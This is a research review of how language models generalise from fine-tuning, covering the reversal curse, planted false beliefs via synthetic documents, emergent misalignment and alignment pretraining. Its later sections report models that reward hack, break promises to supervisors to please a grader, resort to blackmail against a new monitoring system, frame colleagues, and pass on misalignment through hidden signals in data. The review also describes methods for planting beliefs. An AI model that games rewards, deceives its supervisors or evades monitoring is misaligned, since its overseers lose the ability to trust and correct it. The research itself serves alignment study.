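To answer the question about Russ's spouse, the model has to use "Hay" as both an output and an input, because training on the marriage taught it to produce the name and training on the birthplace taught it to look something up when it reads the name. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the internal state that leads a model to output a name may be unsuitable for starting a lookup. Written reasoning avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it as input.

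This doesn't explain why Llama could sometimes go from Nadia to Scala to Scala's creator, which surprised Balesni and colleagues. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) offers a possible reason. It distinguishes components that store a new fact from components that query the stored fact and process the result. It hypothesises that a model learns to do the querying and processing during pre-training, when it is trained on the implications of facts it has already learned. On this account, Llama had already learned to get from Scala to its creator, so it only had to connect the new fact about Nadia to that earlier learning, whereas it had not learned to get from Hay to Showing during pre-training.

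Feng and colleagues distinguish between facts stored in early and late layers. If a model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo, it has to retrieve "Tokyo" early enough for later layers to get from "Tokyo" to "Japanese". If it learns something new about Tokyo, that fact has to be available in the later layers, after the model has identified the city. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* found two comparable routes by copying selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original. The model can retrieve a new fact while it reads the person's name, or at the last token before the answer. Some facts need both routes, and for others either one is enough.

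The wording of the training text also affects whether a model can use a fact. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on invented biographies until they could reproduce the facts almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people, but the models could answer almost none about the other half. Training on more varied biographies fixed this. But Balesni and colleagues used 30 wordings of each fact, so a lack of variety doesn't explain their result.

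### Inferring what no document states

The tests described so far give the model every fact it needs. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can combine many small pieces of evidence to work out a fact that no training document states. They call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 on their five tasks.

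| Task | Training data | What the model must infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions from a code-named city to known cities | Which city it is | Names the city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Results of individual coin flips | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but 22 of 24 models lean towards the right one of two biases |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of functions with random names | The definition of each function | Defines most of the simple functions |
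| Mixture of functions | Outputs of two functions, with no names | Which two functions produced them | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden variables, each 0 or 1, are odd or even | The value of each variable | 80% average probability on the right value, where guessing gives 50% |

In the first task, the model learned about five cities, including Paris, each under a code name such as "City 50337". It saw about 5,000 statements of each city's distance from known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away so that a nearby city couldn't reveal the answer. The researchers then asked which city each code name referred to, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. They also asked about local food, offering dishes from neighbouring countries as wrong answers, and GPT-3.5 assigned 57% probability to the correct dish. To do this, it had to connect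 the code name to a place and the place to its food, again combining a new fact with a pre-trained one.

The model could also invert the functions, working out the input from the output after seeing only inputs followed by outputs. This looks like an exception to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a simple rule, not an arbitrary link between two names, and had already learned in pre-training how to invert such rules. The model was much worse at combining two inferred functions. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one function to the result of another, even though its training included this task with other functions. Facts that a model infers therefore seem no easier to combine than facts it reads.

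The researchers tested whether the fine-tuned model might have memorised its training examples and worked out the answers only when asked. They put up to 200 examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that hadn't been fine-tuned, and asked it the same questions. Without writing out its reasoning, this model essentially failed on the location, coin and parity tasks. The fine-tuned model therefore probably had the conclusions in its weights already, rather than recalling examples and reasoning over them when asked.

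GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both models. They caution that OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned the two models differently, so the gap alone doesn't show that the ability grows with model size. The results also varied a good deal with the wording of the questions.

Models can also infer how reliable a source is in this way, not only hidden cities and functions. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), they learn more from sources that the rest of their training data shows to be reliable than from sources it contradicts.

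### What changes inside the model

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a simple reason why training on distances can teach a model about food. They repeated the locations and functions tasks with Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion weights, and fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set. In a single layer they examined, the added weights pushed the model's internal state in almost the same direction whatever the text was. They also trained one such direction, known as a steering vector, without LoRA and added it wherever the code name appeared. The model could then describe the hidden function.

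Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the base model already has a representation of, say, Tokyo, connected to everything else it has learned about the city. Fine-tuning would then only have to steer the code name towards that representation for the model to answer questions about food and language correctly. If so, the model has learned one new link to knowledge it already had.

Some results complicate this account. The learned direction looked very little like the difference between the model's representations of the real concept and the code name, and repeating the training with another random seed produced a different direction. LoRA on all layers produced almost no out-of-context reasoning on locations and functions, so success depended on limiting the training to one layer, probably because this reduced overfitting. In another task, the model learned almost perfectly to take risks only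 when a trigger was present, but couldn't report that it had a trigger. The single-direction account therefore applies to the cases that worked, and explains little about harder inferences that these models failed to make.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested more broadly whether new learning builds on existing representations. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe, but never showed the models this rule. They taught the models the animals for some places, such as Paris, and tested them on others, such as Munich. They repeated this with 70 kinds of fact and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion weights.

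Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a simple linear classifier could read the original fact, such as a place's continent, from the model's internal state at the place name. This strongly predicted which kinds of fact the fine-tuned model would extend to new cases, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. How well the model could recall the original fact was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. Mehri and Schütze call facts that support further learning "active" and facts that a model can only recite "inert".

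This close match is partly expected, because the classifier and the fine-tuned model do similar jobs. Both learn to sort some places into groups and then have to sort others. The model also often failed to use facts it could recall perfectly well, even though fine-tuning could change all its weights, and this result is more informative. The evidence is still only correlational. A stronger test would take a kind of fact that the model can recall but doesn't use, make it easier to read from the model's internal state, and check whether the model then generalised from it.

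The same tendency to connect facts can lead a model to false conclusions. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on facts about fictitious people. For a fifth of the people, the training data included both a fact and its supposed implication, such as living in Paris and speaking French. For the rest, it included only the fact, and the researchers tested whether the models inferred the implication. They repeated the experiment with unrelated pairs, such as a country and a programming language.

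Huang and colleagues scored each model by the expected answer's rank among all the candidates, with 0 as the top. The average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13 for real pairs of city and language, and between 0.15 and 4.55 for arbitrary pairs. They conclude that one mechanism produces both correct generalisation and hallucination. The best results for arbitrary pairs, such as OLMo's 0.15 for countries and programming languages, support this conclusion, but the worst do not. The candidates were five facts and five implications, so random ordering would give an average rank of 4.5, and a model that had learned only which five were implications would average 2.

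"Hallucination" is also a slightly harsh word here. If everyone in the training data who lives in France codes in Java, it is reasonable to guess that the next person who lives there does too. The model's mistake is to state a guess from a few examples as fact.

Huang and colleagues also show mathematically how such guesses can arise in a transformer with a single layer. The layer turns what it reads into an answer by means of a matrix that is the product of two smaller ones, W_O and W_V:

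W_OV = W_O W_Vᵀ

When gradient descent trains the output and value matrices separately, it favours solutions in which their product, W_OV, has a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). Such solutions reuse a few shared directions instead of storing each person separately, so what the model learns about some residents of Paris carries over to the others. This happens whether or not living in Paris causes people to speak French. When the researchers trained W_OV as a single matrix, the model learned its training data but couldn't extend the pattern. The proof covers only this very small model, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not that it operates in Gemma or Llama.

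### From planted facts to pre-training

Testing a model on planted facts rules out memorised answers, but the model may not treat those facts like facts from pre-training. The reversal curse seems to affect both kinds of fact. Allen-Zhu and Li found it in models trained from scratch. Berglund and colleagues cite Grosse and colleagues (2023), who traced the outputs of pre-trained models back to their training text and found that examples in the matching order had far more influence than those in the reverse order.

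Greenblatt's results indicate that language models can do two-step reasoning, combining two stored facts without writing out the steps, although Balesni and colleagues' first experiment on its own suggests they can't. Questions about real facts can overstate this ability, because nobody can search all of a commercial model's training data to check that an answer, or a shortcut to it, wasn't there. Balesni and colleagues' mixed test, which uses one planted fact and one real one, is the most convincing evidence that models combine facts internally, because it rules out both memorised answers and shortcuts.

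The results of the induction tests are the hardest to extend to pre-training. Treutlein and colleagues trained their models on thousands of statements that were all clues to the same few hidden facts. In pre-training, such clues would be scattered among trillions of unrelated tokens, though they would also be more varied, which might help. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety, such as reconstructing dangerous knowledge that a developer had removed from the training data.

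Experiments with planted facts apply directly to developers who want to add knowledge to a finished model, because they too would fine-tune it on new facts. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on some documents saying that a new product uses a certain component, and on others saying who supplies that component. The experiments suggest that the model will recite both facts but may not be able to say who supplies the component in the product unless it first writes out which component that is.

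## From documents read in training to behaviour

A model can recite a fact from its training documents, and even combine it with other facts, without behaving differently. A harder test is to train a model on a description of some behaviour, with no examples of it, and see whether the model then behaves that way.

### Acting as a described chatbot

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind. They worried that a model might learn about a safety test from papers in its training data, recognise the test later, and behave well only while it lasted. As a harmless stand-in, they invented seven chatbots with one habit each. Pangolin answers in German, for example, and Aardvark answers the name of a country with its international calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, then asked it to answer questions as one of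 them. The prompt gave the chatbot's name but not its habit, so to play Pangolin the model had to reply in German to an English question about the weather.

A model trained on 300 copies of each description scored at most 6%, against 2% without fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. Training on 300 different wordings of each description instead raised accuracy to 17%. Adding examples of how other chatbots answer also helped, but only with the varied wordings. The 17% is an average over the seven chatbots, so a model that imitated one of them perfectly and failed at the rest would score 14%.

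Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions, but larger models were better at acting on them. When the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so that the model had to connect two documents, the best score was 9%.

These scores are now mainly history, since the models date from 2020 to early 2023. Another part of the study matters more for what later training can add. Berglund and colleagues took a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, asked it in English for a film review by Pangolin, and used reinforcement learning with the reward

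R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × german(y)

where sentiment(y) runs from 0 to 1 and german(y) is 1 if answer y is in German and 0 otherwise. A model that had trained on the chatbot descriptions was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 steps, and its average reward reached 9.16. A control model, trained on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin, never found the German bonus and levelled off at 0.94.

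This illustrates the sampling problem in reinforcement learning theory and a way around it. The control model presumably wrote in German too rarely for the reward to reinforce it, while training on the descriptions made German answers common enough to be reinforced. The model could already write some German, so it only had to learn from the documents when to use it.

### Planting a belief with synthetic documents

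Synthetic document fine-tuning extends the idea of varied wordings to whole documents. Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2025 as a way to change what a model believes. "Belief" here describes behaviour: a model believes a claim if it answers and acts as if the claim were true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, describe a version of the procedure in detail:

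1. A language model writes five to eight paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, including its background and consequences.
2. It lists six to ten key facts about that world and eighteen types of document that might mention them, such as news articles and textbook passages.
3. Another model writes the documents in different styles and lengths. Some state the claim outright, and others mention it in passing or take it for granted.
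4. An editing step removes hedges, placeholders and any hint of the real fact.
5. The researchers fine-tune the target model to predict the next token of these documents, as in pre-training.

The description of the world keeps the documents consistent. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, the documents would have to agree on whether a year on Earth still had the same length.

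In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deep such beliefs go. They planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. For each fact, they used 40,000 synthetic documents, each starting with a marker, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and the marker, the model mentioned the planted fact in answers to unrelated questions.

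One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. None of these requests mentioned the false temperature, but the model's answers were generally consistent with it. A model trained on documents describing inverse-cube gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Much of this effect came from the variety of the documents, since training on paraphrases of the world description generalised less well.

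Slocum and colleagues then challenged the beliefs directly. They told the model that its fine-tuning had contained something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text based on the false claim. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Most beliefs survived, and the fine-tuned models often defended them with details from the invented world. More reasoning didn't correct the beliefs either. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that 350°F is the common advice, but still chose 450°F.

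The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that use the model's internal state to separate true statements from false ones. An ordinary probe classified most planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. It did the same for claims that the researchers had only asserted in the prompt. Models readily gave up those claims when challenged, so passing this probe is weak evidence of deep belief.

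For a stricter test, they planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained new probes on statements that included these facts. The table shows the results alongside those of the challenges.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Under direct challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Generally holds | Misses all of them |
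| Event before the training data end | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Generally holds | Misses three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Generally holds | Detects them |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fails for some facts | Detects them |

The probe's ability to detect the false claims doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the probe may have picked up on the wording of the documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. The model's behaviour with blatant falsehoods is clearer evidence of a limit. The model that had learned inverse-cube gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the claim as false when asked to criticise a text that made it.

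The scores also have a built-in bias. A language model judged which version of the fact each answer fitted, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous answers, so the results cover only answers that clearly fitted one version.

### Putting the false fact in the prompt

Slocum and colleagues also tried to produce the same beliefs with a prompt. They had Claude write 20 system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message) for each false fact, and kept the most convincing. The models used the false facts in practical tasks but often dropped them when challenged. It is reasonable for a model to treat claims from a prompt this way, but it makes prompting a poor substitute for training if researchers want to study how a model behaves when it holds a false belief.

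Fine-tuning a separate model for each fact is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would treat any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt as true. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag, and tested it on facts not in the training set. They counted a response only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's responses met this standard, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

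The model came close to models fine-tuned on each fact separately on questions about consequences and on rough estimates, except for events after its training data ended. In practical tasks, it mentioned the prompt much more often than the fine-tuned models did. It also gave in more often when a user insisted twice that reliable sources contradicted it.

Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt. This raised the scores, but the reward was almost the same as the test, and they acknowledge that the model may only have stopped mentioning the tag. To check, they translated the model's internal states into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". The translations contained many of these terms when the original model read a false fact in the tag. When the trained models read one, the translations contained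 about as few as they did for true facts.

A model can treat a claim in its prompt as its own knowledge, but only after fine-tuning on a great many documents that teach it to do so. The model trained this way kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, while models fine-tuned on each fact separately lost that ability.

### When the documents have the wrong effect

In *Negation Neglect* (2026), Mayne and colleagues found that models trained on documents that describe a claim as false came to believe the claim. Models handled the denial correctly when the same text was in the prompt. As with the reversal curse, the models failed to draw a conclusion from training text that they draw easily from a prompt.

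Next-token training is a plausible explanation. A sentence denying that cakes bake at 450°F still contains the words "cakes bake at 450°F", and training makes that sequence more probable. To learn the denial, the model must also learn that these words came with a rejection, and apply that later when the rejection is no longer in its context. A developer who tries to correct a false belief by training on documents that repeat and deny it may therefore strengthen it.

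Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a failure that is harder to detect, because the planted belief passed the usual tests. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Researchers at Anthropic had found that models that learn to reward hack can become broadly misaligned, deceiving people, cooperating with malicious users and undermining oversight. The same researchers largely prevented this misalignment by adding to the training prompts an instruction that described reward hacking as acceptable, although the model still learned to hack. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

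Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could have the same effect in advance. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model's output then endorsed reward hacking in direct answers, in related tasks and under hostile questioning. It also described the model's own hacked solutions more favourably.

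Next they trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose incorrect tests it could pass only by cheating. They measured misalignment with simulated conversations and two longer scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in the other it could frame a colleague to gain more influence.

The documents made misalignment worse. The four reward-hacking runs that started from the document-trained model had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five that started from the original model scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With inoculation prompts, the original model learned to hack but scored about as well as models that had never learned to hack.

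Some of the increase was present before reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail scenario, but the pattern remained when Jose and Stastny left that scenario out. They suspect that the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment. *Negation Neglect* suggests how this could happen. One of Jose and Stastny's documents begins with an old example of reward hacking as a warning about AI, and only then explains that researchers have come to see such behaviour as useful. Thousands of such documents would repeatedly pair reward hacking with misalignment, even while rejecting the connection.

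The comparison with inoculation prompting is imperfect. An inoculation prompt appears during training but not in the later tests, so the model may learn that hacking belongs to that particular situation. The documents provide no such signal, because the model has the same beliefs in training and in the tests. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) provides some support for this reading. It trained behaviours into a model under a prompt that gave it a role, such as a competitor. The behaviours spread much more widely when the model had first been trained to respond in that role as it normally does. A measure of how far reward hacking stayed confined to the competitor role fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. The inoculation prompt may therefore have worked partly by separating training from ordinary use, whatever it led the model to believe.

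Inoculation prompting also doesn't always work. Jose and Stastny report that a replication by the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models tested.

### Narrow training with wide effects

The misalignment that follows reward hacking is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in many other areas. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) first described it after fine-tuning models to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code.

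Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) later found the same kind of spread without any misconduct in the training data. Models they trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave in general as if they came from the nineteenth century (recounted in Terry, 2026, *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*). This is probably because old bird names appear in pre-training text alongside old spellings, opinions and facts, so a small shift towards writing like someone who used those names could bring out the rest.

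Fine-tuning on a few answers can therefore change a model's behaviour far more widely than training on thousands of documents about that behaviour. The model had probably already learned what people believed in the nineteenth century, and fine-tuning made it answer as one of them, so such a result doesn't show that it learned anything new about the period.

Terry tested whether this reasoning could predict a result. He fine-tuned one Qwen model on 99 examples of support for sports teams from the American South, and another on 98 examples of support for teams from coastal states. He expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. Both models' political answers changed, but in similar ways, with no clear lean to either side. Each sometimes rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, while the original model almost always gave 9.

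When Terry asked the models to explain such answers, they often contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. The fine-tuning may only have taught them to express opinions, or made them less coherent. So a change in answers to unrelated questions doesn't show that a model has taken on a persona unless those answers are also consistent with each other.

Training data can even pass on misalignment without describing or demonstrating it. In an experiment from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then had it generate number sequences. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. The meaning of the training text cannot explain this result.

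### Documents about AI in pre-training

If documents can change how a model behaves, the many stories and articles about dangerous AI in pre-training data might make models behave like the machines in them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with different amounts of text about AI. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, and told them to answer as an AI assistant. They used two sets of scenarios, and had put synthetic documents about similar situations into the training data for only one set.

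| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that carried over to scenarios they didn't cover. The evidence that stories of bad AI make models worse is weaker. Removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices, but adding documents about misaligned AI raised them by only six percentage points on the matching scenarios and not at all on the others. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a score of 45% or 51% may reflect little preference either way.

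The benefit persisted after Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily target a behaviour that the model already represents clearly.

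Documents added only near the end of training can also affect behaviour. Adding half a billion synthetic tokens in the last 1% of base-model training led to 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training, compared with 13.2% when about ten times as many tokens were spread over the whole of training. Average scores on capability benchmarks fell by two to four points.

This study tested small models on two-choice questions, with one training run per condition and no reinforcement learning on reasoning. As in Jose and Stastny's study, the documents changed the models' answers about how an AI should behave but didn't protect them against emergent misalignment from later narrow training. According to Jose and Stastny, Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) also found that the benefits of documents about alignment often disappeared in more realistic tests.

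### Activating an association or overriding one

Jose and Stastny propose that documents can create a new association in a model more easily than they can override one from pre-training. To test this, they wrote about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link that the original model didn't make. Neither the documents alone nor reward hacking alone made the model's ethical answers much more consequentialist, but the two together did. The documents therefore changed what the model learned from later training, whereas documents meant to break the link between hacking and misalignment had failed to do so.

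This distinction explains several of the other results. Fine-tuning on bird names or insecure code has wide effects because it activates associations the model already has. Tice and colleagues' documents could change a preference that was weak to begin with. Slocum and colleagues had the most trouble getting models to believe claims that contradict basic science, where existing beliefs are strongest.

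The cake temperature result counts against the simplest version of the idea, since the documents did override a fact that the model knew. But Slocum and colleagues tested what the model said and did afterwards, not what it would learn from further training. A model could answer according to a planted belief while an older association still determines how it generalises. Next-token training doesn't force it to give up the old association to learn the new belief. The model that used inverse-cube gravity in its calculations, but rejected the idea in someone else's text, seems to have kept both.

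Jose and Stastny acknowledge that their control doesn't isolate the cause. The two sets of documents differed in length, subject and the kind of behaviour they were meant to affect. Documents that link reward hacking with helpfulness are meant to break an old association, but they also create a new one. The study used only one model and one training environment, with far fewer tokens than a developer could use.

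There is also no agreed way to measure how strong an association is before training, so researchers risk calling it strong just because the documents fail. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer a possible starting point in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. Before any narrow fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal states as it read the evaluation questions, and found that these states could predict how misaligned its answers to each question would be afterwards. This suggests that part of the pattern is already in the model before fine-tuning, although they describe some of the correlations only as potential signals.

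*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the rate at which a trained persona appears outside its training domain can often be predicted from the rate inside it. But researchers have to fit this relationship separately for each pair of domains, so Terry couldn't have used it to predict whether sports and politics were connected. To test Jose and Stastny's idea convincingly, researchers would need to measure the strength of many associations, predict which ones a fixed number of documents could change, and only then train the models.

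### Using opposite beliefs to measure a model's aims

Planted beliefs can be useful even when researchers don't know exactly how deeply a model holds them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Both aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so ordinary behaviour doesn't show which one the model is following.

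Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of the same model and gave them documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They then put each copy in a situation where it could finish a programming task only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor.

They did this with two checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. The earlier checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%. The effect of the planted belief therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

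Comparing models trained on documents that express opposite beliefs removes side effects that both sets of documents share. This mattered for the early checkpoint, which broke its promise less often after training on either set than before, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. Comparing a trained model with the original checkpoint would have combined this effect with the effect of the belief.

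The late checkpoint might also have absorbed the documents more fully, which would widen the gap even if its aims were unchanged. A separate set of tests on coding style counts against this explanation. The model increasingly followed the grader's preferences during training when the documents set them against someone else's, but the gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved.

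Højmark and colleagues used training documents rather than the prompt to convey the grader's preference, for two reasons. Some of the claims were so implausible that the model would probably have disbelieved them in a prompt, and a capable model might have recognised the test and answered accordingly. Documents reduce both problems, but a small gap remains ambiguous. What the grader rewards may not influence the model's behaviour, or the documents may have changed only what the model says about graders. A large gap is more informative because something in the documents must have changed the behaviour, but it still doesn't show what the model believed about its real grader before it was trained on them.

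These methods measure a model's inclinations better than its abilities. GPT-3 could already write German, Llama could describe a blackmail plot, and o3 could break a promise. Training on the documents affected when the models did these things. Berglund and colleagues recognised this limit in 2023 and suggested a harder test, in which the model must perform a task that the documents describe but that has no examples in pre-training.

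## The same material learned in context and by fine-tuning

The failures with reversed facts and denied claims suggest that models draw better conclusions from text in the prompt than from text in their training data. A fair test has to give a model the same new material in both ways.

### Invented facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues made this comparison with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). Their largest dataset describes 110 categories of animals and objects. The relations between the categories come from the real world, but invented words replace the nouns, verbs and adjectives, so dogs are "gruds", mammals are "abmes" and warm-blooded is "rony". The researchers wrote the facts into 2,200 short articles, then either fine-tuned the model on the articles or put them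 in its prompt. They tested whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than wrong answers that were true of other categories.

| Test | The articles state | The model must infer | Advantage of the prompt over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Gruds are a type of abmes | The same fact in other words | Some |
| Reversal | Gruds are a type of abmes | Abmes include gruds | Larger |
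| Syllogism | Gruds are abmes, and abmes are rony | Gruds are rony | Larger |
| Category inference | Only which larger category something belongs to | Everything that follows from that | Minimal, and both did poorly |

The gap was widest on the dataset of fictitious celebrities from the original work on the reversal curse. With the whole dataset in its prompt, Gemini reversed the facts almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero because it always chose names that had appeared as the second half of a training sentence, whatever the question.

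Fine-tuning did better when other facts supported the reversed fact. A model that learns that birds include eagles, and separately that eagles have wings, may reach "eagles are a type of bird" by association. This may be why the fine-tuned model beat chance on reversals in the large dataset. It also beat chance on a separate set of syllogisms, perhaps because the valid conclusion is sometimes worded like the premises.

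The comparison wasn't exactly equal. Because very long prompts confused the model and many articles repeated the same information, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the articles in the prompt for the largest datasets. The invented words probably also lowered the prompted model's accuracy, which fell considerably on reversals when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. The advantage of prompting also depends on the model. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the material in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

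### Adding the conclusions to the training data

If a model can draw a conclusion in context, developers can have it write the conclusion down and then train on that text. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence separately, and they also gave it the full dataset and asked what followed from each article given the others. Fine-tuning on the original articles plus these inferences did much better than fine-tuning on the articles alone, and in many cases better than prompting.

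Everything in the added text followed from the articles, but the text stated conclusions that the model would otherwise have had to work out from its weights. However, the instructions for rewriting sentences included examples of reversals, so the researchers had to know which kind of inference the model would need.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tried to avoid this by teaching a model to reason in writing about facts in its weights. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on articles about two invented worlds, 7,140 for each. For the first world only, they showed the model a few examples of useful reasoning from a stronger model, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 974 prompts, rewarding correct answers. They also trained the comparison models with reinforcement learning, but without written reasoning, so that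 any difference would come from the reasoning.

On syllogisms about the first world, the reasoning model did about as well as a model with all the articles in its prompt, and better than one trained on added inferences. It did nearly as well on the second world, where it had not been trained to reason. The model trained on added inferences about the first world did no better on the second world than a model given plain fine-tuning.

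Reinforcement learning taught the model to recall relevant facts in writing and combine them. This also worked on facts about the second world, which were not part of that training. Because the second world had the same overall structure as the first, with different names and many different properties, the result shows transfer to new facts more clearly than transfer to new kinds of problem.

Strict reversals, where the model can only reach the answer by reversing a learned fact, remained difficult. On the second world, the reasoning model did better than the model trained on added inferences but far worse than one with the articles in its prompt. On the first world, training on added inferences worked better than reasoning, but Chaudhry and colleagues think this was because those inferences included the test questions themselves.

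On the celebrity dataset, the reasoning model worked around the problem by recalling one celebrity after another and checking each description against the question. Asked which free-diver swam with the Kraken, for example, it went through an architect, a hoverboard racer and a crime writer. This uses the facts in the direction the model learned them, from name to description. It works only if the model produces the right name and recalls the description correctly, and the researchers had to train the model to produce random names from the dataset before the names would come up at all. Accuracy on the first attempt stayed low. The method would be far less practical for the millions of people mentioned in pre-training data than for the 120 names in this dataset.

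### Learning an artificial language

Fine-tuning does better than in-context learning when the test is recognising more examples of a kind the model has already seen, rather than inferring a new fact from old ones.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial languages. A grammar builds each string by applying rules at random, such as one that expands a symbol into either "9 8 7" or "8 7" with equal probability. Since the researchers made up the languages, they could not have appeared in any model's pre-training data. The researchers gave each model between 1 and 1,024 strings, either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt, with no instructions.

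They then compared the probabilities the model gave to new valid strings and to invalid strings that differed by a single edit. The score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The probability of valid strings alone would be misleading, because training also raises the probability of nearly valid strings.

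After fine-tuning on 512 strings, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model families scored from 0.59 (Llama 3) to 0.78 (Qwen and Mistral). Fine-tuning also scored higher in most models when both methods used the same number of strings, although prompting came close in Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. When Ghosh and colleagues tested the models on related languages with one to five altered rules, the two methods did equally well, and both worked only when one rule was altered.

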